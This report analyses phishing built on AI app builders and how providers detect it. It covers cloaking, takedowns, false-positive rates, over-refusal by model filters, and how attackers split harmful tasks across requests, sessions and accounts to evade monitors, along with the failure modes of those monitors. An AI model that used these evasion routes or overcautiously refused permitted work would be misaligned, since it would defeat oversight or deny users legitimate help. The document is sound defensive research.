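An outside crawler sees only the pages a server sends it, but the host can also read the site's code. This is a big advantage against cloaking, in which a site shows crawlers a harmless version. A cloaked site needs some way to sort its visitors, for example by network address or browser, and the host can look for that code in the project.

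Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers*, examined the source code of 2,245 phishing kits collected from malicious websites. They searched for three ways of turning away unwanted visitors: rules in the server's configuration files, instructions that tell search engines to stay out, and filters in the program itself. They found at least one of these in 920 kits (41%). Only 17% of the kits disguised their code in a way that the search recognised. Venturi and colleagues suggest that kit makers care more about keeping scanners out than about hiding how the kit works, which would help a host that can read the code.

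A search for known tricks misses new ones, so the team also trained classifiers on the structure of the kits, such as the number of files and the functions they use. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It identified kits that turn visitors away with 98% precision and 95% recall. Because kit makers reuse a lot of code, it still reached 96% and 93% when the team trained it on a fifth of the kits instead of four fifths.

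In a harder test, the researchers left one trick at a time out of the training labels and checked whether the same forest classifier could still detect kits that used it. It detected 73% to 96% of them, depending on the trick.

These results are of limited use to a host because every kit in the collection was malicious. The classifiers learned to separate phishing kits that turn visitors away from phishing kits that don't. They never had to tell a phishing site from an honest one, so the 98% is not the precision a host could expect on its customers' sites. The task was also somewhat easier because one input was whether a kit contained the files in which two of the three tricks appear.

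Rejecting any code that contains such functions, as Venturi and colleagues suggest hosts could do, would be a bad rule for an AI app builder, because many honest site owners ask search engines to stay away from private pages, and some block visitors from certain networks. Code that turns visitors away works better as one signal among several, with more weight if the project also contains a bank's login form.

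Most kits are also written in PHP for conventional web servers, while many builders produce JavaScript apps with a separate database, so a builder would need to train its own classifier. But it would have more information than a conventional host, which receives only finished files. The builder has the prompts, every earlier version of the app, and a record of which project the user copied. If it removes one fake parcel page, it can look up every other project that started from the same template.

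Generated pages also share recognisable features. In *PhishGen*, 73% of screenshots belonged to their model's largest group of near-identical designs. The models closely copied the underlying structure of real login pages but often left out the font and line-spacing rules that professional sites set. Criminals' kits, by contrast, are much heavier and contain outdated styling code from the old pages they copy.

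Signs of quick generation would help a mail filter or a general web host, because a login page that names a major bank and shows those signs is suspicious. They prove very little on an AI app builder, where a model generates every site, including a legitimate bakery's. *PhishGen* compared its fakes with real brand sites and with phishing kits, but not with honest generated sites. A builder would do better to compare new pages with the ones it has already removed, although two login forms from the same model may look alike by chance.

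### What a scanner can miss

A provider can make cloaking harder by visiting each site from different networks and with different browsers, then comparing the results. Differences between visits are a warning sign, although legitimate sites also vary by country and device. Reading the site's code is more reliable, as long as the provider hosts the code that controls what each visitor sees.

Some attackers hide the fake login page behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. One such puzzle led visitors from Lovable to a fake Microsoft page. An automated scanner that stops at the puzzle finds a page with no brand and no password field. A victim who solves it may feel reassured because it looks like a routine security check.

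Trend Micro, a security company, counted fake CAPTCHA pages on the free subdomains of three platforms in 2025. It found 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify, another web host. The campaigns started in January, increased sharply from February to April and picked up again in August.

The counts don't show that Vercel is the riskiest place to build a site, because they are small, cover only what Trend Micro came across, and don't account for the number of sites on each platform. Vercel also hosts code from any source, so a fake CAPTCHA there may not have come from v0. Trend Micro suggests that attackers may know Vercel and Netlify better because those platforms have been around longer.

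Some of these pages were easy to spot, since six of the ten addresses that Trend Micro lists as examples contain the word "captcha". Real CAPTCHAs are normally part of a site that does something else, so a project with only a puzzle and a link to another domain deserves a closer look even if the scanner can't get past the puzzle.

Other pages forward the visitor without showing a puzzle. Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing* reports that attackers who impersonated banks often used Lovable for both redirects and CAPTCHAs.

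To judge a page like this, the scanner has to follow the link and examine the page it leads to. Trend Micro recommends tools that trace the whole chain of redirects. But the last page is on a server that the builder doesn't control, and its owner may cloak or replace the page at any time.

A site can also change after it passes a scan. Rescanning on every republication catches edits to the code, but many sites load part of their content from a database, which the owner can change without republishing. Crissy Field's analysis gives a rough idea of how common this is, although it studied data leaks, not phishing. KIberblick reports that 34,545 of the 159,041 projects used Supabase, the database service that Lovable most often connects, and that 24,664 of these sent database records to any visitor on the first page load. So at least 15% of the projects loaded data that could change without a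 republication to trigger a scan. A daily rescan covers these sites, and a builder that runs the database could also rescan a site whenever its visible text changes substantially.

### What removal does

How a provider removes a site depends on what it controls. Cloudflare can disable access to content it hosts. When a site uses Cloudflare's network but is hosted elsewhere, Cloudflare shows visitors a warning page. If Cloudflare is only the registrar and can't show a warning, it suspends the domain name. An AI app builder can disable access to any site on its own servers, which is the most effective of these measures.

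When Lovable suspends a project, it emails the owner the reason. Suspension evidently doesn't erase the project, since the company can restore it after a successful appeal. Keeping the project also preserves evidence that may lead to related sites. The current rules, from February 2026, give Lovable the final say on how to interpret them.

As a milder sanction, Replit staff may send a warning and unpublish an app, according to Replit's *Strike system FAQ*. The user can publish it again after making it comply with the rules. This is fair to someone who broke a rule by accident, but a fraudster could also republish after a cosmetic change, so the revised app needs a new scan.

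Removing a page that only redirects to a fake login is worthwhile even if the login page stays up elsewhere. The links in emails already sent stop working, so the attacker has to send new ones, though no takedown can recover passwords that people have already entered.

Removing a site also doesn't stop the attacker from starting again. In *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in October that a removed shop can be back the same day. A fraudster using an AI app builder can paste the old prompts into a new account, which on some platforms is free and requires only an email address. Under the September 2025 version of Lovable's rules, repeat offenders risked a ban and the loss of their credits, which is a weak deterrent for someone on a free plan.

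Takedowns are more effective when providers also remove connected sites and accounts. TechRadar reports that Lovable took down a group of phishing sites with hundreds of domains in the same week it was reported. After copyright complaints in the second half of 2025, Cloudflare looked for signs linking accounts and automatically cut off 59,843 related accounts from its storage service. An app builder could do the same for phishing, and could add the code of each removed page to its publish-time check to catch new copies before the phishing emails go out.

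## How often legitimate users are blocked, and what it costs them

Every control that stops fraudsters also stops some honest people. The number depends on how closely honest cases resemble criminal ones when the provider has to decide, and the harm depends on what the user has already built by then.

### Honest requests that read like criminal ones

Almost any site with user accounts needs a login page, so an app builder can't treat a request for one as suspicious in itself. A company's name and logo don't show whether the request is fraudulent, since an employee has as much reason to include them as an impostor does. Often the user doesn't work for the company. A freelance designer building a client's portal may have a new account, a free webmail address and another company's logo, just as a fraudster might.

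Staff phishing training is harder to judge, because security teams send their colleagues fake phishing emails to see who falls for them, and the exercise only works if the fake is convincing. Prompt filters look for words like "phishing" and "fake login", so they may refuse a security team that describes the job truthfully and accept a request from a thief who leaves those words out.

People learning web design also copy famous sites for practice. A reviewer who removes a student's copy of a login page under Lovable's ban on clones has applied the rule correctly but still blocked a legitimate user. If a provider counts only decisions that break its own rules as errors, it will miss cases like this.

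The model can ask what the page is for. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking the purpose of a requested item before starting work. An honest user can answer in one sentence, but a fraudster can lie just as easily. Malloy and Tegawende gave every model they tested a false but respectable reason, and few refused. Newer models aren't always more careful. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

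A model can also fulfill part of a request. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user wanted a scene for a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 engaged with the scene but left out the script of the call, which would have worked just as well in real life. An app builder could handle phishing training in a similar way, by making a page that discards whatever people type and records only that they pressed the button. That would be enough for most training, and anyone who wanted to steal what people typed would have to add that function later, in a change the builder could inspect.

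### What the live site can settle

Once a site is published, the provider can check facts about it. For example, a company can prove that it controls its domain by adding a record to the domain's settings. This would distinguish an employer building a benefits portal from a fraudster building the same portal, as long as the provider checks the company's real domain and not a lookalike that the fraudster bought.

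The login form is also useful evidence, though less so than on the wider web, because an honest app and a fake one may both send passwords to the builder's own backend. A scanner can submit a made-up username and password, which an honest login page will reject because they match no account. A phishing page has no accounts to check against, so it may accept them. A careful thief can program the page to reject the first attempt, so the builder should also check how the database stores passwords. Well-made sites store only a scrambled version, while a thief needs the readable text. However, some beginners store readable passwords by mistake.

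Return visits may be the best evidence that an app is legitimate, although they take time to appear. Staff use a benefits portal repeatedly, whereas a phishing page gets a burst of strangers who each visit once.

Even then, a provider can't always tell a phishing training exercise from a real attack on a single company's staff. Both produce a burst of one-time visitors, who arrive from an email at a page that imitates a brand the account holder doesn't own. The difference is whether the employer agreed, and nothing on the website can prove that. The provider would have to ask someone at the company, using contact details it found independently.

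A practice copy has no visitors, and its form doesn't send data anywhere. It is still ambiguous, because a phishing page can look the same the night before a campaign.

### The arithmetic of rare abuse

Suppose people start 100,000 projects a day on an app builder, 1% are harmful, and the builder's control catches 90% of those. These figures don't describe any real company.

The control catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful projects. If it also flags 1% of the 99,000 legitimate ones, it produces 990 false positives, and its precision, the share of flagged projects that are harmful, is 48%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there are 99 false positives and precision is 90%. The table also shows this calculation for a builder where only one project in 1,000 is harmful.

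| Harmful projects | False positive rate | Harmful projects flagged | Legitimate projects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

In the second row, the control flags 999 projects a day, about nine in ten of them harmful. That total is close to the roughly 1,000 that Lovable reported blocking. But a control with a false positive rate of 0.91% would also flag 999 projects if only 0.1% of all projects were harmful, and 909 of those flagged would be legitimate. An outsider who saw only the total could not tell which of the two controls produced it.

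A prompt filter's mistakes add up over the many requests in a project. If the filter wrongly blocks a share *f* of legitimate requests and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a user who sends *n* requests meets at least one is:

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, a user who makes 200 such requests has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 87%. At 0.05%, the share of traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ would have refused, it is about 10%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a project that sets off the filter once will probably do so again. Fewer users would therefore be affected than the figures suggest, but those users would be blocked repeatedly.

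### What the developers' own tests show

Model developers test whether their models refuse malicious coding requests, and some also test whether the models complete legitimate ones. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on the first test, so the two results are informative only together.

Anthropic publishes test results for Claude Code, its coding agent, on both malicious and permitted requests. Its testers wrote 61 malicious prompts, including requests for malware, code that floods a site with traffic, and software that secretly monitors people. They wrote another 61 for sensitive but permitted work, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. They ran each prompt ten times, with the agent's usual tools and system prompt but without the extra filters Anthropic may add in its products.

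| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Opus 5 was the most helpful to both honest and malicious users. But the trade-off between helping honest users and refusing malicious ones varies by model. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, but Mythos 5 failed only a third as many legitimate ones.

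At these error rates, a builder with 100,000 projects a day, 1% of them abusive, would stop 67 more harmful projects a day by switching from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1, and would block nearly 1,300 more legitimate ones. That overstates how often ordinary users would be blocked, because Anthropic deliberately chose sensitive legitimate prompts, and most people's projects are nothing like them. The samples are also small. Mythos 5.1 would have scored 98.4% if it had failed one of the 61 legitimate prompts all ten times and completed the rest every time.

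Claude Opus 5.5 moved the balance further towards helpfulness later in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, of the models compared, it helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. By contrast, Anthropic found that the earlier Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

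OpenAI's results are harder to compare. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure covers only malicious requests. On a different set of difficult requests, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely to harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. It also lists fraud among the requests that Astra handles more safely as an agent, and fraud is closer to phishing than anything Anthropic names among its malicious coding prompts.

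### When filters send honest users to a weaker model

Those tests mostly concern the model itself, but customers also deal with the filters around it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that had nothing to do with attacking computers. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity filters.

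The earlier Fable 5 had a similar problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5's filters passed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused almost every question about biology or cybersecurity.

Anthropic has since loosened some of these filters. According to SecurityWeek, it expected the filters on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. But it made the filters on Fable 5.1 stricter than those on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and it acknowledges that they will still block some harmless requests. OpenAI was similarly cautious with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity filters block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges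 that this can inconvenience honest users and lets them retry on a less capable model.

Passing a request to a weaker model is a sensible compromise when the danger comes from the strongest model's abilities, because honest users still get an answer and attackers get less help. It would do little against phishing, because a weaker model can also build a fake login page. In Malloy and Tegawende's test, a builder that passed requests from Claude Opus 4.5 to the older Opus 4 would have produced phishing pages instead of refusals.

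### What one mistake costs

A refusal blocks one request and wastes some of the user's time. Nobody else sees it, and the user can explain, rephrase or try another builder. Refusal is more serious for someone who runs phishing-awareness training, because every project may trigger the filter. It can also affect later requests if the provider keeps a record of it. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so an honest user it misjudges could have trouble with more than one request.

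Removing a site can stop a running business. Customers see an error page, links in old emails stop working, and the owner may lose orders without knowing how many. Visitors who learn that the host removed the site for phishing may not come back after the host restores it.

The total harm to honest users is roughly the number of legitimate cases a control checks, multiplied by its false positive rate and the harm from one mistake. If a typical user sends 200 requests to build one site, a prompt filter checks 200 times as many cases as a scanner that checks each site once. With equal false positive rates, the scanner does more total harm only if a wrongful removal is more than 200 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. A removal could easily be that harmful to a shop in December, but probably not to a hobby page.

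A provider can reduce the harm each mistake does to legitimate users, as well as the number of mistakes. When a scanner is unsure about a site, the provider can leave the site up while a reviewer checks it, and an honest owner whom the reviewer clears never learns about it. Reviewing an uncertain prompt this way would hold up the user, who is waiting for the agent to write code. The provider could also disable only the form on a suspicious site, which would stop a phishing page from collecting passwords but leave a wrongly flagged bakery's menu and opening hours online.

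### Complaints from people who were blocked

Complaints on public forums show what can happen to a user who is blocked by mistake, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because most people who lose a site don't post about it and some who do may have broken the rules.

In January 2026, a business used a Google forum to appeal against the suspension of its site on Firebase, Google's app-hosting service. *Stuck appeal ticket* (rblackler, 2026) describes a form where people could apply to appear in two digital magazines. The form asked for a name, an email address and an Instagram handle, but no passwords or financial details. The business suspected that an automated system had reacted to the app's development and testing. A scanner that looks for brand names next to forms might also have reacted to "Instagram", but nothing in the thread confirms either explanation. The business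 already had a case number, but a community manager replied the same day that the forum was for other products and that appeals had to go through the Google Cloud console.

Users of Google AI Studio, which builds apps with Google's Gemini models, described a milder problem in *Publish wizard stuck in infinite loop*. Their attempts to publish failed with the message "Suspicious activity detected". One had made a tool that scores website design, and another had made a library of policy documents. For at least two of them, the old version of the app stayed online and only the update failed. A failed update is much less harmful than losing the site, unless the update fixes a security hole.

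The designer of the scoring tool asked Google's cloud billing team for help. The team confirmed that the account was in good standing but couldn't inspect AI Studio, a separate system. Google's staff on the forum suggested using a private browser window, disabling extensions and, for free-tier users, linking a billing account with prepaid credit. This advice suggests that the check was reacting to the user's browser or account rather than the app, and it may have had nothing to do with phishing. One user had already tried a second browser without success, and another stopped trying for fear of setting off more restrictions.

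A browser can also warn people away from a site that is still online. In *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the owner of two domains registered on July 15 wrote that Safari began showing the warning on July 22. Google's blocklist had no entry for either domain, and other browsers opened both normally. A second developer with the same problem redirected the old address to a new domain, which Safari flagged when it was only hours old.

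One participant then found that all four domains were on servers belonging to Aeza, a Russian hosting company under US sanctions since 2025. Aeza is reputed to be a "bulletproof" host, one that protects criminal customers from complaints. The participant concluded that Apple was judging the sites by Aeza's other customers. Apple didn't confirm this in the thread, and nobody there independently established that the sites were harmless. If the theory is right, the owners lost visitors because of what those other customers had done.

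### Sharing a domain with criminals

AI app builders expose their users to the same risk, because free sites on a platform usually share its domain. A blocklist can name a single page or subdomain, but a cautious company may find it easier to block every address under lovable.app. That would block a bakery's site along with the phishing pages. Lovable would not have suspended the bakery's site, so the baker would have no suspension to appeal.

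Phishing pages that a builder misses can also harm its honest users. If a builder relaxes its controls to avoid annoying customers, mail filters may start to distrust its domain and block emails that link to those customers' apps.

Paying users can move to their own domain, but a new domain has no good reputation yet, and an existing warning may remain after the move. The second Safari developer believed that the warning had followed a redirect, like the one Lovable normally sets up from the old lovable.app address. That is one person's guess about an undisclosed system, but a user with a flagged site would be wise to resolve the warning before moving.

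### Appeals

A user who thinks Lovable wrongly suspended a project can reply to the notification or email the abuse team with the project ID, the account's email address and an explanation. If Lovable mistook a site for phishing, the user should also send the site's URL and describe what the site does. Lovable promises to review every appeal. Its appeal instructions set no deadline, though it promises a 24-hour one for confirmed phishing reports.

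Acting on reports first makes sense because a real phishing page can produce more victims every hour it stays up. But an honest owner whose site is blocked also loses money every hour. A provider could prioritize appeals from sites with a long history, returning visitors or a verified domain, since a mistake does the most harm there and the evidence of honesty is strongest.

Appeals work best when the notice explains what the scanner found. An honest owner who reads "Your form sends passwords to an outside server" knows what to fix, whereas one who reads "suspicious activity" is left guessing, as the AI Studio users were. But a criminal can use the same explanation to get past the scanner next time. A provider could reduce this risk by naming the problem on the page without disclosing how it was detected.

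Refusals seldom need a formal appeal, because rephrasing does the same job faster. It also works for people the filter was right to refuse.

### Verified users

Another remedy is to check who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions, one with strict filters for the public and another that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use. SecurityWeek reports a similar arrangement for Opus 5, in which approved businesses and researchers get looser limits.

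An app builder could do this for phishing trainers. They are relatively few, they have contracts with their clients, and they need the same exception repeatedly, so one check could prevent hundreds of wrongful refusals. The builder could require trainers to name the company they are testing and allow visitors only from that company.

Extending the identity requirement to everyone who wants a login page would do more harm than good. Many people use these tools because they are just starting out, and a student or first-time shop owner may have no registered company, website or professional references. Established firms would pass easily, while newcomers would wait or give up. The builder would also have to store identity documents, which are valuable to thieves. Verifying who someone is also doesn't establish what they plan to do. A criminal could buy or steal a verified account, and looser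 limits would make such an account worth more.

Under a narrower rule, the builder would ask for proof only when the control has flagged a project. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, that means 1,890 projects a day instead of 100,000. Suppose that 95% of the honest users can prove they are legitimate and 10% of the fraudsters can fake the proof. Both figures are invented. The builder would then block 810 harmful projects and about 50 legitimate ones, so precision would rise from 48% to 94%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

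For a company portal, control of the company's domain is better evidence than a passport and takes a few minutes to show. A freelancer could ask the client to show it. The student with a copied login page has no such proof, but could keep the project private so that nobody else can type a password into it.

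## When a harmful task is split into harmless-looking requests

A fraudster who expects a refusal can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, such as ones that honest customers might make every day. A filter that checks one request at a time evaluates each part without the others. A filter that checks the whole conversation does better until the user starts a new one, because most tools then begin with an empty history, while the user still has everything from the earlier conversations.

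More accurate filters don't help here, because even a perfect judge of single requests would let all five through. None of them breaks a rule. Real attackers already work this way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic report on a campaign against thirty targets, in which the attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding agent.

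### The theoretical limit

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proved that any guaranteed defence against splitting costs honest users something. They measure how far a model's answers help an attacker towards a forbidden conclusion. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability *p* before asking and *p′* afterwards, then:

**leakage = p′ · log(p′ / p)**

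Someone guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right. If a few permitted answers raise that to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log(3.6), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms.

If a defence keeps the expected leakage from any single answer below a limit, ε, the theorem guarantees only that the total over *k* separate conversations stays below *k*·ε, plus an extra term if the answers depend on one another. To hold the total at a fixed level, the provider has to lower ε as the number of requests grows.

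Glukhov and colleagues describe one defence that would meet such a limit. It gives the real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns an empty reply, where *t* is ε divided by the most that one answer could leak. If the provider allows 100 independent requests to leak no more in total than one unfiltered answer could, *t* is 1%. An honest user with the same kind of question also gets a real answer 1% of the time.

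That defence is deliberately crude, but a further theorem puts an upper bound on how much honest users can learn under any defence that meets the limit. The bound is tightest for people whose questions are close to the forbidden ones.

The mathematics deals with knowledge, so it doesn't transfer directly to phishing, where the thief needs no secrets, only somebody to build the fake login page. But honest customers need the same parts as the thief, so the reason for the trade-off still applies. The proof about separate conversations assumes a defence that has no record of earlier ones, so keeping a record is the obvious thing to try.

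### How much splitting helps an attacker

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested splitting on two harmful objectives, phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon. They broke each objective into parts and gave the same parts to nine models in three ways, with 20 runs of every combination and 1,080 runs in all. The average success rates were:

- All parts in one request: 18.7%
- One part at a time in the same conversation: 26%
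- Each part in a separate session: 37.4%

The threshold for success was lenient, since a run needed only half the points on a checklist, which for phishing meant four out of eight. Two of those eight points were for leaving out "demo" labels, and some models earned them without ever making a page, so the 37.4% is not the share of runs that produced a usable phishing kit. The increase is more trustworthy than the rate itself because the checklist was the same each time. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the failures when the parts arrived separately, which is what we would expect if models refuse mainly when they can recognise the whole plan.

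Splitting the task made no meaningful difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't produce a login page in any of their 60 phishing runs, however the request was presented, while GPT-5 mini produced one in 82% of its runs. An app builder worried about splitting should probably review its choice of model before buying a monitor.

### Monitoring a single conversation

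The simplest monitor with a memory rereads the whole conversation each time a new message arrives. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* on 1,165 simulated agent conversations, half of which carried out a harmful task in pieces. They let each monitor flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. With Google's open model Gemma 4 as the judge, a monitor that read single messages caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that read everything so far caught 95.6%.

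They counted the monitor's first flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the task. At its best setting, the monitor with the full history gave a well-timed first flag in only 17% of harmful conversations. Nearly all its other flags came too early, often during preparation that did no harm by itself. Telling the monitor to judge only the agent's latest action, while still showing it the full history, raised the figure to 43% and barely reduced the number of attacks caught.

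An early flag still stops a phishing page, but the provider then has to justify the block by pointing to steps that honest customers also take. Even when the model declined at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of those conversations with most of the models tested.

A false positive rate of 10% would be too high for any app builder. If one conversation in 200 were harmful, fewer than one in twenty flagged conversations would be harmful, even with 95.6% recall. The user can also continue the task in a new conversation.

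### Keeping a record for each user

A provider can track a user's requests across conversations. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built an early defence that does this. It kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. Keeping only the latest requests wasn't enough, because ordinary requests soon pushed out the suspicious ones.

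They measured the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful user above a random honest one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. With the larger of two models as the judge, the figure rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. Attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still cause more false alarms.

Magnet records something else: the parts that the user has obtained. Experts first list the parts of each attack they want to catch. After every session, a language model reads what the assistant produced, without the user's prompts, and marks which of the listed parts are there. Software then merges the marks from all of that user's sessions. In the notation of the paper, each session is a row of zeros and ones, *v*, and the user's record is:

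**V = v₁ OR v₂ OR v₃ …**

A part stays in the record once any session has supplied it. Magnet flags the user when the record contains a chosen share of the parts of any one attack. With five parts and a threshold of 80%, it might go like this:

| Session | Parts in the output | User's merged record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | No flag |
| 2 | None | A | No flag |
| 3 | B and C | A, B, C | No flag |
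| 4 | B again | A, B, C | No flag |
| 5 | D | A, B, C, D | Flag: four of five parts |

Because Magnet checks the output, a false but respectable reason in the prompt doesn't lower the count. Repeats and unrelated sessions don't lower it either. A reviewer can also see exactly which parts triggered the flag, which is more useful than a suspicion score alone.

### How Magnet compares with other detectors

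Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors, all using the same language model as the judge. The per-session detector judges each session separately. The compressed-history detector selects the 20 messages from all of a user's sessions that most resemble known attacks and gives one verdict on them.

They ranked the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

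**F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)**

F1 is an average of precision and recall that falls closer to the lower of the two, so a detector can't score well by flagging only the easiest cases. The per-session detector had 96.2% precision and 44.6% recall, which gives an F1 of 61%, compared with an ordinary average of about 70%.

The paper calls its 336 test cases balanced but doesn't give the split. Its percentages exactly fit 168 attacks and 168 benign cases, which is enough to calculate the false alarms and Magnet's precision. The last column applies the precision formula to a platform where 0.5% of users are harmful.

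| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms in 168 benign cases | Precision at a 0.5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 3 | 11% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 7 | 8% |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 6 | 10% |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet caught 126 attacks and the compressed history caught 121, a difference too small to show which method is better.

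The case for Magnet's merged record is stronger when an attacker floods the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the compressed-history detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. The results are still noisy, though. With 15 copies, the compressed-history detector had higher recall, at 71% to Magnet's 62%.

### What a flag is worth when abuse is rare

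Six false alarms in 168 cases is a false positive rate of about 3.6%. On a platform with 100,000 users, 500 of them harmful, Magnet would catch 375 harmful users and flag about 3,550 honest ones, so about one flag in ten would be correct. A provider could use these flags to decide whose projects to inspect first, but banning people based on them would be reckless.

The estimated false positive rate is also based on only six false positives. The true rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 7.6%, which would put the precision between 22% and 5%.

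The ranking of the detectors also changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5%, Magnet's F1 drops to 17% and the per-session detector's to 18%, so the per-session detector, which came last in the test, finishes very slightly ahead. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test.

The false positive rate on a real app builder could be higher or lower than Magnet's. Some of Magnet's benign cases were failed attempts at an attack, and flagging one of those is hardly a mistake. The others were ordinary chatbot conversations, most of which don't involve building anything, whereas an app builder's honest customers constantly make parts that a phishing operation also needs. That difference would probably raise the rate.

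Magnet's record also keeps entries indefinitely, so honest customers become more likely to be flagged the longer they use the service. Suppose that each session of an honest web designer has a 2% chance of containing any given part, independently of the others, and that four of the five parts trigger a flag. The designer has a 0.5% chance of being flagged after 10 sessions and an 87% chance after 100. The 2% is invented, but with any fixed rate above zero, the chance would eventually approach 100%. The provider could let old entries expire, but it might then miss an attacker who spreads the requests over a long period. It could instead keep a separate record for each project, but an attacker could then get a blank record by opening a new project.

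Magnet has two further limits that its designers acknowledge. It can find only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, and it assumes that the attacker stays on one account.

### When the attacker has several accounts

That assumption is weak on a builder that requires only an email address to sign up. If one account obtains A and B and another obtains C and D, neither account's record reaches the threshold.

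Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that looks for related requests across all accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar earlier ones. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. About 99% of traffic never needs this slower step.

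The new monitor was tested on hacking tasks hidden in ordinary traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns, depending on the setting, and refused 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0% and refused 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the standard one caught 55%, with each refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. Abuse may make up an even smaller share of traffic on a large app builder. The paper says the method doesn't solve the problem.

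In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and used no account data. They trained a small model to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even when their wording has little in common. A second model, left untrained, helps keep honest users who share a topic from being grouped as if they shared a harmful goal. TwinGate caught over 76% of harmful goals with a false positive rate below 0.2%, which looks far better than any other result in this section.

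Four months later, Bowen Sun, the lead author, published a harder test with a different team. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included many honest requests for exactly the functions that the attacks needed. Each defence could block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, TwinGate blocked nothing, and none of the ten defences tested gave robust protection.

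The same paper explains why with a proof that compares two worlds in which the same requests arrive from the same accounts in the same order. In one, a single person owns the accounts and combines the answers, while in the other, the accounts belong to strangers who never meet. The provider's records are identical, so any defence that relies on them must act identically in both worlds. It either lets the attacker through or blocks the strangers, even with more computing power or a longer history.

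Defenders need to get information that the requests don't contain, or change what attackers can do. The paper suggests reliable ways to link accounts, a cost for opening new ones, and control over how people use the answers. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details or device fingerprints, which are harder to change from one account to the next than a user ID.

### Does the finished site reunite the parts?

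Unlike a chat service, an app builder that hosts its customers' sites can inspect the finished pages and take them offline, so it already has some control over how customers use the model's answers.

The best argument for scanning as a defense against task splitting is that a fake login page has to work as a whole when the victim opens it. If the builder hosts all of it, the published version contains A to E together, however many requests, sessions or accounts went into making them. The scanner can therefore check the finished page without reconstructing the attacker's plan.

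Post-deployment scanning has an advantage against split requests because it inspects the assembled project. But the builder can also check the whole project during generation, which covers the same code before the site is published. Splitting defeats filters that read messages one by one, but not every control that acts before publication shares this weakness.

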